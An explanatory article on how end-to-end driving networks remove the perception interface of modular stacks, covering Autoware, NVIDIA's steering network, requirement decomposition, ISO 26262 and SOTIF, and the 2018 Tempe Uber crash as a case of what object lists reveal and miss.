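# End-to-end driving models and the loss of a perception interface to specify and verify

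## What is a perception interface, and which driving systems lack one?

An automated driving system turns readings from cameras and other sensors into commands for the steering, brakes and throttle. For more than two decades, most engineers divided that job among separate programs, an arrangement called a modular stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual division. A perception component detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and velocities. A prediction component forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. A planning component then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with speeds attached, and a control component converts it into commands.

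The components of a modular stack exchange data in formats their designers fixed in advance. The perception interface is the format in which perception passes its description of the scene to other components, usually a list of objects with their class, position and velocity. Because the format is fixed and its entries describe things on the road, an engineer can compare any entry with what was there.

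Some newer systems have no such description. One neural network takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory or a steering angle. If anything in the network corresponds to "pedestrian on the left", it is only a pattern of numbers in its inner layers.

### A pedestrian near a crossing

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing without traffic lights, 40 metres ahead, while a pedestrian on the pavement walks towards the same crossing. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source modular stack, describes each message that its components exchange, so this pedestrian can be followed through the software. Autoware's *Perception* defines the object list. Each entry has the fields below, with values invented for this example.

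| Field | Content | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that distinguishes this object from the others | 4f1c… |
| Existence probability | How likely it is that anything is there | 0.96 |
| Classification | Classes from a fixed set of twelve, each with a probability | pedestrian 0.93, unknown 0.07 |
| Pose, with covariance | Position and orientation, with their uncertainty | 40 m ahead, 4.2 m left, give or take 0.3 m |
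| Velocity and acceleration, with covariance | Current motion, with its uncertainty | 1.4 m/s towards the road |
| Predicted paths | Future positions, with a confidence for each path | over the crossing 0.7, along the pavement 0.3 |
| Shape | A box, cylinder or polygon, with dimensions | cylinder, 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m tall |

Perception also sends planning a point cloud with the ground points removed, the state of each traffic light, and a grid giving the probability that each cell holds an obstacle. The grid marks cells the sensors cannot observe as "unknown".

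Autoware counts prediction as part of perception, so the entry already contains future paths. If a pedestrian moves towards a crossing or stops near one, and can reach it within the time the forecast covers, Autoware's *map_based_prediction* adds a path to the far side, on the assumption that the pedestrian intends to cross.

Autoware's *Crosswalk* documents a planning module that handles only crossings. The module keeps only objects of the classes that the operator has selected, such as pedestrians and bicycles, and draws an attention area around the crossing. If an object's predicted path enters that area, the module computes how long the car and the object will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. With the margins in the documentation's illustration, the car may continue only if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. Here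 the car needs 4 seconds and the pedestrian 3, so the module inserts a stop point into the car's path. Later planning stages work out the exact positions and speeds. Autoware's *Planning* shows that a validator then checks the finished trajectory before control receives it, and that a separate message records why a module stopped or slowed the car.

Engineers can trace errors along the same route. Autoware's developers warn that perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which can make the car brake sharply at an empty crossing. An engineer with a recording of the drive can find the entry classed as "pedestrian" at the pole's position and conclude that perception failed while planning followed its rules. The developers also offer a setting that ignores stationary objects that suddenly appear at crossings with traffic lights. It prevents some false stops but may ignore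 a real person whom perception detected late.

A driving system can have a perception interface even if its components are learned rather than written by hand. Perception in modern stacks relies heavily on neural networks, and Autoware has an optional learned planner that replaces the rule-based modules. That planner still takes the list of tracked objects as input, so the interface remains.

In safety engineering, a *requirement* states what a system must do or avoid, such as giving way to pedestrians at crossings. A *specification* makes requirements precise enough to decide whether a system meets them. For perception, it might require the object list to contain every pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error below half a metre. *Verification* means showing, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the system serves its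 purpose in real use, and it can reveal that the specification was wrong or incomplete. All of this applies only within an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers intend the system. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, opened its Austin service in March 2025 within a fixed area. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that it enlarged the area as data confirmed how the system performed there.

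### The same scene in a camera-to-steering network

The chip company NVIDIA built a system with none of these intermediate messages. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to steer from a single front camera. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters solely to reduce the squared difference between its steering command and the human driver's. To teach it to recover from mistakes, they added images that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

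Thirty times a second, this car's network took in an image and passed it through a normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three further layers. Its only output was the inverse of the turning radius, which was negative for a left turn, zero for straight ahead and positive for a right turn. It had no output for braking, so it could not have stopped for the pedestrian at the crossing, even if its layers had detected them. The team had trained it only on footage of drivers keeping to their lane, and it did that narrow task well. On a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

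Later networks output whole trajectories with speeds, so they can stop the car. Like the 2016 network, many of them have no intermediate entry for a pedestrian that an engineer could inspect. Bojarski and colleagues designed the 2016 network's convolutional layers to extract features from the image and its last layers to act as a controller, but they observed that training everything together leaves no clean break between the two. They deliberately trained it this way to avoid having to name in advance the features that matter, such as lane markings or other cars, because features chosen for human convenience need not be the best ones for driving.

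A follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), located the parts of an image that most affected the network's steering, among them lane lines, parked cars and grass at the road's edge. In a test on 200 images, shifting only these influential regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the entire image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence about which pixels drive the output, but it does not provide the class, distance or velocity that a specification for the pedestrian would mention.

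### From ALVINN to the planning-oriented models

The idea is much older than NVIDIA's network. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His paper *ALVINN* describes a network in which a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs, each for a different sharpness of turn. He trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images. It then drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

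Pomerleau also examined what the hidden units responded to. After training on roads of one fixed width, most of them acted as filters for entire roads in particular positions. After training on roads of many widths, a typical unit responded to a single road edge instead. Nobody had specified either scheme, and changing the training images was enough to switch between them. Pomerleau considered this a key advantage because the data, rather than the programmer, determined which features mattered. The same property makes it hard to specify in advance what perception must report.

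Direct imitation of steering ran into limits after 2016. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a basic one in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. At a junction, the right action for the same image can be a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers began to give the network a route command as well. Another limit is that a network that drifts away from human driving enters situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors then compound.

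Researchers later put structure back into end-to-end models. The best-known result is UniAD, which combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network. It won the best paper award at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that UniAD's modules connect through "task queries", which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. The same review notes that UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop, on recorded drives where the model's output can't affect what the cameras record next. VAD, a related model, followed UniAD's design but, according to *AutoMoT* (2026), simplified it with a vectorized description of the scene.

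### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

People call both UniAD and the 2016 steering network "end-to-end", although UniAD has named modules for detecting objects and mapping the road and the steering network has no such modules. Guan and colleagues consider the term overloaded.

In training, "end-to-end" refers to the path that error signals take. A neural network learns by computing gradients, which measure how a small change to each adjustable parameter would raise or lower the error at the output. In a traditional stack, each learned component has its own measure of error, so a detector gets better at detection whether or not the improvement helps the planner. End-to-end training sends gradients from the driving output back to the layers that process the sensor data, so every part adapts to the final task.

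When "end-to-end" describes a system's architecture, it means that the system turns sensor data into a driving decision and nothing in between has a defined meaning. *Monolithic* is a clearer word for this.

A driving system can be trained end-to-end and still have separate modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." He was speaking in a March 2025 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Drago Anguelov*. He favoured a few large components and added that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program (one through which gradients can flow) that runs from raw sensor data to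 a plan or a control command, and they also note that it need not be a single black box. A safety engineer therefore cannot tell from the label "end-to-end" alone whether a system has anything between camera and steering to test.

Driving systems fall along a range:

| Architecture | What planning receives from perception | Training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | An object list and other messages in a defined format | Component by component | Autoware |
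| Jointly trained, modules kept | Learned vectors from modules with named tasks | All modules together, towards the plan | UniAD |
| Hybrid | Learned vectors, plus explicit objects and road layout | Whole system together | Waymo's current driver |
| Monolithic | Nothing with a defined meaning | Whole system together | NVIDIA's 2016 network |

The boundaries are blurry, especially between the two middle rows. EMMA, a research model that Waymo published in 2024, is hard to place in any row. It is one large network that turns camera images into a trajectory, but it can also output objects and road elements. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov nonetheless described it to Understanding AI as monolithic, which is reasonable because a model that can list a pedestrian does not necessarily use that list when it plans.

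### What companies deploy in late 2026

Almost everything publicly known about commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them, which disclose architecture selectively. Waymo gives one of the fuller accounts in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes a hybrid system whose components are trained together and exchange learned vectors. The system also outputs explicit objects and road elements. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire on the road. A third component uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

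By August 2026 Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a move from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, but rejects a single network from raw pixels to steering and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. His judgement rests on unusual experience, but Axios pointed out that it also serves Waymo commercially because it sets a higher standard for newer rivals.

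NVIDIA, which supplies technology to carmakers, presented a platform for developing automated driving in early 2026 that includes an open-source driving model. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz plan passenger cars that drive themselves under human supervision, starting in 2026. NVIDIA's design pairs the learned driving model with a second, conventional stack.

Tesla's driving software is near the monolithic end of the range. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network from camera input to vehicle control. Most customers use the software under supervision, but Tesla also began a robotaxi pilot with it in Austin in June 2025, using only cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said the company once preferred explicit modules because they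 were much easier to debug, but gave them up because human values were so hard to write into code.

Wayve, a start-up founded in 2017, likewise describes one large network for the whole driving task, and was still preparing to bring it to market in late 2025. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram but could find no account of how it works. The article's author suspects that Tesla and Wayve both play down how modular their systems are because investors like the simpler story. "A single network" could describe anything from NVIDIA's 2016 design to a model that reports every object it detects, and the companies' descriptions do not show where their cars fall in that range.

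## What could engineers require of a perception module, and what did such requirements miss?

Suppose the car approaching the crossing is now doing 50 km/h, and the safety requirement on the whole vehicle is that it must not hit a pedestrian. The team building perception cannot test its work against that requirement, because it includes nothing about cameras or an object list. Engineers therefore use *requirement decomposition*, which means deriving requirements for the components so that if every component meets its own, the vehicle meets the original.

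### From a stopping distance to an object list

The derivation starts with the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres per second. Assume that the brakes take hold half a second after the pedestrian is confirmed on the object list, and that the car then decelerates at 6 m/s². Assume also that perception runs at 10 frames per second and confirms an object only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, so that a false detection in a single frame does not trigger the brakes. In the worst case, the pedestrian comes into range just after a frame is captured, and confirmation takes 0.3 seconds.

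| Phase | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the detection | 13.9 × 0.3 | about 4 m |
| Responding | 13.9 × 0.5 | about 7 m |
| Braking | 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) | about 16 m |
| Total | | about 27 m |

The range requirement is therefore that perception must start detecting any pedestrian in the car's path, or about to enter it, at a distance of at least 27 metres. The latency requirement comes from the half second shared by perception's computing time, the planner and the brakes. If engineers allot perception 0.2 seconds, the list must arrive no more than 0.2 seconds after the images it is based on. The car travels another 1.4 metres for every further tenth of a second of delay.

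A miss-rate requirement also needs a risk target. Suppose, for illustration, that a car must brake hard for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and that its developers accept one collision from a missed pedestrian in 10 million hours. Perception may then fail to confirm the pedestrian in time in at most 1 of every 10,000 such encounters. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of twenty will fail about 14% of the time if it starts at 27 metres, because it must detect the pedestrian in all three available frames. If it starts at 40 metres, it has 12 frames in which to get three detections in a row, and its chance of failure drops to roughly 1 in 10,000. The tolerable miss rate therefore raises the required range from 27 metres to 40.

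That last calculation is optimistic because it treats each miss as independent of the one before. A detector that overlooks a dark coat in one frame will probably overlook it in the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle directly ahead in the same lane for 38 frames in a public dataset of recorded drives. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns more generally that such a decomposition may be invalid if it neglects dependencies. It is safer to state and test the miss rate per encounter.

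Requirements must also limit false detections, since a module could avoid missing any pedestrian by reporting them everywhere. A car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there risks being hit from behind. The severity of a false detection depends on how long it lasts as well as how hard it makes the car brake. One measure in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* gives its worst score to a false object that lasted 24 frames and required gentle braking, rating it worse than two that lasted three frames and required braking about four times as hard.

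These requirements let the planner assume that any visible pedestrian who is within 23 metres and in the car's path, or about to enter it, is on the list as a confirmed entry, and that the list is no more than 0.2 seconds old. If the list shows nobody there, the planner may hold 50 km/h. The assumption does not cover a child behind a parked van, so the planner must slow down on its own wherever the sensors cannot see. It also holds only under the conditions used in the calculation. On a wet road where the brakes manage 4 m/s², the 27 metres become 35, and the planner must either get a longer range from perception or drive more slowly.

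Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that such a requirement should specify the facts to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, motion and activity, and the conditions that affect how well perception works, including lighting, occlusion, clothing and crowd density. Detection range, timing and uncertainty bounds should vary by scenario. Engineers must also decide which pedestrians count, since a person 20 metres away can be irrelevant if they are behind a fence. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) proposes counting an object if the minimum rules of safe behaviour would require the car to respond to it.

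### The assume-guarantee rule

What the planner assumes and what perception guarantees are the same statement, and formal verification has a rule for arguments of this shape. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system in which assumption A holds, property P holds too. For the crossing, the simplest version of the rule reads:

- ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the planner, brakes and car avoid the pedestrian, provided that the object list satisfies A.
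- ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: the sensors and perception produce a list that satisfies A, with no further assumption.
- Therefore ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩: the two halves running together avoid the pedestrian.

The stopping-distance arithmetic is a small proof of the first line. The second line is about perception alone, so a team can work on it without knowing how the planner works. If the carmaker fits a new camera, it only has to show the second line again. But the rule needs an A that both halves can refer to, so perception has to pass the planner something with a defined meaning.

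### Computing what perception must get right

In the crossing example, a person worked out A by hand. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute it. Its example is an airplane that steers itself along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the airplane's distance from the centre line and its angle to it from a camera image. A controller then uses these two numbers to command left, right or straight on. The safety limits, supplied by an industrial partner, require the airplane to stay within 8 metres of the line and to turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

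The researchers divided each number into three bands and modelled the controller and the airplane's motion as a system with 99 states, leaving out the camera and the network. With perfect perception, the model never broke either limit, so any violation had to come from perception errors. They then let perception report anything and found every sequence of events that ended in a violation. Working backwards from the violations, they also marked as unsafe every state from which the airplane's motion would lead to one whatever perception reported next. An algorithm removed all of these, leaving the *weakest assumption*, which is the least strict requirement on perception that rules out every violation. A perception system keeps the airplane within its limits if, and only if, it satisfies this assumption.

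From this they extracted requirements on single images. Suppose the airplane is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing further right by more than about 12 degrees. The network may report the correct band for both distance and angle. It may also place the airplane near the centre if it gets the angle right, or report an almost straight heading if it gets the distance right, but it must not make both mistakes at once. These three reports are permitted because the controller commands a left turn for each. An ordinary accuracy score would count two of them as errors, although neither endangers the airplane.

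An airplane's true position isn't known in service, so the team also computed a stricter assumption, with 7 states, that refers only to the network's outputs. When they divided the distance into 101 bands instead of three, the model of the controller and airplane grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

All of this concerns the first line of the rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of the second line infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can write a precise mathematical model of the camera and the effects of weather and light on its images. They instead used the assumption as a *runtime monitor*, which stops the system when a report from the network breaks the assumption. To estimate how often that would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and put the frequencies into a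 probabilistic model. With the monitor in place, the modelled airplane never broke a limit, but the probability of a stop approached 1 as the run got longer. It rose much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The stops are unsurprising, because in the error frequencies the paper prints, the network reported an airplane in the left-hand band as being in the central band 68% of the time.

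The taxiway example involves only two numbers, three commands and no other traffic. On a street, the object list changes length and the planner has far more than three options, and the authors acknowledge that the number of states can explode. For now, the method is most useful for showing that a perception requirement can be exact and still allow some perception errors.

### Splitting a risk target

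Car developers usually have to meet a risk figure rather than an absolute rule. ISO 21448, an international standard, deals with harm that occurs when nothing in the car has broken but some function was not good enough, such as a detector that overlooks a pedestrian. According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard offers little help in turning an acceptable risk for the vehicle into numbers for its parts. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard's subject.)

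They began with a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one event in 1.5 million hours, which an earlier thesis had derived from US accident rates. They then wrote the risk as a sum over the system's possible shortcomings. Each term multiplies four probabilities: that the shortcoming occurs, that it occurs in a situation where it matters, that nobody can then avert the accident, and that the resulting harm has the severity in question. They attributed the entire risk to perception, reasoning that planning and actuation are mostly deterministic and that engineers can verify them thoroughly in simulation.

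To set a limit on position errors, Yu and colleagues simulated a car at 130 km/h following another at 80 km/h. Their driving policy was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published formula for the minimum safe distance, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 109.4 metres. If perception reports that gap when the true one is shorter, and the leading car brakes to a stop, the follower hits it. Yu and colleagues accepted collisions with a speed difference of up to 50 km/h, so they allowed a position error of at most 17 metres. A similar calculation gave a limit of 10 km/h for velocity errors.

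Those 17 metres are almost exactly the distance a car needs to brake to a stop from 50 km/h, so a car that falls 17 metres short hits the vehicle in front at about that speed. That limit may be defensible between two cars with crumple zones and airbags, but it would permit an impact at full speed with the pedestrian at the crossing. The number is a requirement for highway traffic under one policy and one judgement about acceptable harm, and a developer who changed any of these would have to derive it again.

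For missed objects, they used recorded highway traffic to estimate how often a vehicle that vanished from the list for one second would lead to a collision, in each 25-metre band of distance. The limits are strictest at short range, where a miss most often leads to a collision. Perception is allowed to miss a vehicle 25 to 50 metres ahead 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or about once in 170,000 hours. Between 175 and 200 metres, the limit is 1.56 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about once in 640 hours. They divided the total allowed risk in the way that would need the least test driving to confirm.

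They then derived an error budget for the camera and lidar detectors that feed an object tracker. They varied the quality of each detector's output, observed the effect on the tracker, and estimated how much each input contributed to missed objects using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Under the resulting budget, the lidar-based detector may miss 3.49% of objects and the camera-based one 9.67%. Their false detection rates may be as high as 68% and 74%, respectively, because the optimisation considered only missed objects.

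The last step is flawed because it compares a rate per frame with a limit per hour. The paper reports that a tracker fed by detectors at these levels missed objects at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, and concludes that it meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At ten frames a second, the measured rate comes to about five missed frames an hour. The limit is also for objects that disappear for one second, which is a different event from a single missed frame. So Yu and colleagues show how to split a risk target into perception requirements, but leave open whether any existing perception system meets them; the tracker they used had a miss rate of 4.8% on the original data.

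### Can anyone specify "pedestrian"?

"Pedestrian" is the only term in the crossing requirement that is not a number or a piece of geometry. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how this affects the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify each component's behaviour and then verify every refinement of the design against that specification. A learned detector has a set of training images instead of a specification, and such a set is always incomplete.

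Salay and colleagues also discuss a deeper objection, which they credit to Spanfelner and others, that recognising a pedestrian may be inherently impossible to specify. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, because people also rely on examples. A person in a wheelchair presumably counts, as does a worker climbing out of a manhole. A child on a scooter or a shop mannequin on the kerb is harder to classify, and even a definition that handles all four will soon run into a case it doesn't cover. In practice, the people who label the test images decide what counts. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance* observes that perception datasets serve as the requirements because nothing better is available, and that this takes no account of safety.

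The objection rules out only a complete specification. Salay and colleagues, who also advised against end-to-end learning, recommended that the standard relax its demand for complete specifications of perception and require partial ones where possible. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which engineers can use to filter out false detections or to check a network after training. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which develops a formal logic for writing such requirements, argues that without requirements any behaviour is acceptable and nothing can be tested.

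Engineers can also write the requirement without the word "pedestrian", because the stopping-distance calculation did not depend on what the object was. A requirement that the list contain any solid object above a certain size in the car's path, whatever its class, would protect both the wheelchair user and the mannequin. It works less well for someone still on the pavement. To forecast whether a person will step out, the software has to treat them differently from a lamp post, and in Autoware the predicted path across the road depends on the object being classified as a pedestrian.

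### What a list of objects leaves out

Some of the people who build these systems have a more practical complaint, that even a correct object list omits things a driver needs. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* relays his examples, which include whether to steer around a puddle by briefly using an empty oncoming lane, and whether animals by the road mean to cross or stay put. An object list has no obvious field for how unpleasant a puddle is or what an animal is about to do. Elluswamy has also argued that such an interface loses information, and that carrying every uncertainty through it is hard. End-to-end training spares engineers from having to choose the fields, which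 was also NVIDIA's reason for using it in 2016.

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov agrees with much of this, and told Understanding AI that one cannot list a set of variables sufficient for good driving: "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." In early systems, a programmer might have decided that the record for a vehicle would hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Some of these fields are of little use in a given situation, while a detail without a field may be crucial. A learned vector for a pedestrian could reflect the position of the head, arms and legs.

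Two people stand at the kerb of a crossing with the same class, position and velocity. One has looked at the car and is waving it through, while the other is reading a phone and drifting forward. Their entries in Autoware's object list can be identical, apart from any difference captured in their predicted paths. A planner that receives only the list has to treat them alike, so it will either stop needlessly for the first or take a risk with the second.

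Engineers can add a field for gaze or for gestures, and each addition helps, but the list is never complete. The argument therefore refutes the idea that a fixed list is *sufficient* for driving well, but it is much weaker against the idea that some entries are *necessary* for driving safely. Whatever else the car needs to know, it needs to know when somebody is in front of it. Dolgov himself does not conclude that the modules should be removed, and he described a monolithic design as "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's engineers know what each module is for, so they can test it separately, for instance by checking that the sensor module has found every object known to be in a scene.

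Partial requirements are also more useful when engineers choose them according to the consequences of perception errors. *The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that a perception component is safe, counts an error only if it fits a pattern of misperception that an analysis has linked to a hazard for the vehicle, whereas a standard accuracy score counts every error. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, applied the same idea to training. They estimated how much each perception error would increase the risk to the whole system, penalised the network accordingly and generated extra training data where the risk was greatest. In simulated encounters between aircraft, a vision-based collision avoidance system trained this way had a 37% lower risk of collision than a baseline system.

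The drawback is that the requirement is no longer about perception alone. The thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* points out that whether a missing or wrongly classified object leads to danger depends on the rest of the processing chain and on the situation, so it derives its perception requirements for one decision-making module at a time. TaxiNet's tolerance for error likewise came from its controller. If the planning team changes its software, the perception team's requirements may change too, even though the format of the list stays the same.

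### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own developmental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software reported in the final seconds:

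| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
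| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected her about 107 metres away. A car at that speed, about 20 metres per second, needs roughly 49 metres to stop after first detection, assuming the braking and delays of the crossing example. The system also kept tracking something at her position until the crash. It would therefore have passed a requirement on detection range that ignored the object's class.

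The failure was in how the software used the class. It forecast an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and neither did pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. As a woman walked steadily across the road, each change of class made her a new object with no history, and the software treated her as stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and was designed to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm. By then the strongest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

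This case supports critics of the interface. The fixed set of classes had none for a person walking beside a bicycle, who fits neither "pedestrian" nor "bicyclist" well. The sensors had tracked her for several seconds, but a rule attached to the label discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. A system with learned representations would not need such a rule, but it might still have failed to brake, since people pushing bicycles across dark roads are also rare in training data.

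The same records also let investigators find the fault. Because the system logged a class and a predicted path at each moment, they could establish that the sensors had reported no failure, that the system had detected the woman early, and that its prediction went wrong each time her class changed. Uber then altered the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and to stop holding back the brakes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the later software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation tested several changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

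The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone distracted her, rather than the system's classification of the pedestrian. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

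Partial requirements can exclude a known danger only if somebody writes it down. People crossing away from crosswalks were a known danger. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered such people and their training included them, but the software had no goal to assign to them. A requirement that an object keep its past positions when its class changes would have taken one line, and engineers could have tested it on recorded object lists without driving a car.

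## What happens to safety requirements when the whole driver is one network?

A requirement to keep an object's past positions applies to one component, the tracker. The car safety standard ISO 26262 formalizes this link: engineers must assign every safety requirement to some part of the design and be able to trace it from the danger it prevents to the test that checks it.

### From a hazard to a unit test

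The procedure starts with hazards, which in this standard are dangers caused by malfunctions. Suppose a software fault could stop the car from braking for the pedestrian at the crossing. The software company itemis explains that engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and whether people could still avert the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, or give it the label QM if ordinary quality management is enough. This hazard would probably get D, the most stringent level, because a collision could kill the pedestrian, city cars meet pedestrians constantly, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

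*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps that follow. Engineers write a safety goal to prevent the hazard, then refine it into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally hardware and software requirements. They design a software architecture, divide it into units, and test the units, then larger and larger assemblies. Every requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it came from, and a higher ASIL requires more rigorous methods. The table shows these steps for one hazard, using the numbers from the braking example.

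| Step | Modular stack | Monolithic model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian | The same |
| Safety goal | The car must not hit a pedestrian | The same |
| Functional requirement | Detect pedestrians and brake for them | Brake for pedestrians |
| Technical requirement | Detection starts at 27 m or more; the list is at most 0.2 s old; the brakes manage 6 m/s² | The network commands braking in time; the brakes manage 6 m/s² |
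| Software architecture | Detector, tracker and planner, each with its own requirements | One element |
| Software unit | The tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row | None |
| Unit test | Feed the tracker recorded detections and check what it confirms | None |

The hardware requirements remain in the right-hand column because the brakes are still a separate part. The most detailed software requirement anyone can write is that the network must brake in time for pedestrians, which only restates the safety goal. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, defines an architecture as a representation that identifies building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and that allocates requirements to those blocks. A monolithic model is represented as one block, so its requirements can't be divided among smaller blocks.

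A single network also rules out a common way of making level D easier to meet. The standard allows engineers to give redundant requirements to two sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. For example, a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector might each be required to detect pedestrians. Inside one network, the layers share weights and inputs, and nobody can show that one part would still work if another failed. The whole network therefore has to meet level D, including any part that only makes the ride smoother, unless engineers add a second system outside it.

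### The argument against end-to-end learning

Salay and colleagues saw this conflict in 2017 and used NVIDIA's steering network as their example. Their argument has four steps:

1. ISO 26262 assumes that software is a stable hierarchy of components. Human assessors rely on the hierarchy to understand a complex system, and formal methods rely on it to analyse the system part by part.
2. In an end-to-end network the unit level no longer exists, if a unit is a distinct component that a team can develop independently of the architecture.
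3. An analyst may find parts of the trained network that seem to have separate functions. That structure emerged in training, however, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily.
4. End-to-end learning is therefore incompatible with the standard's assumptions, and the standard should not encourage it.

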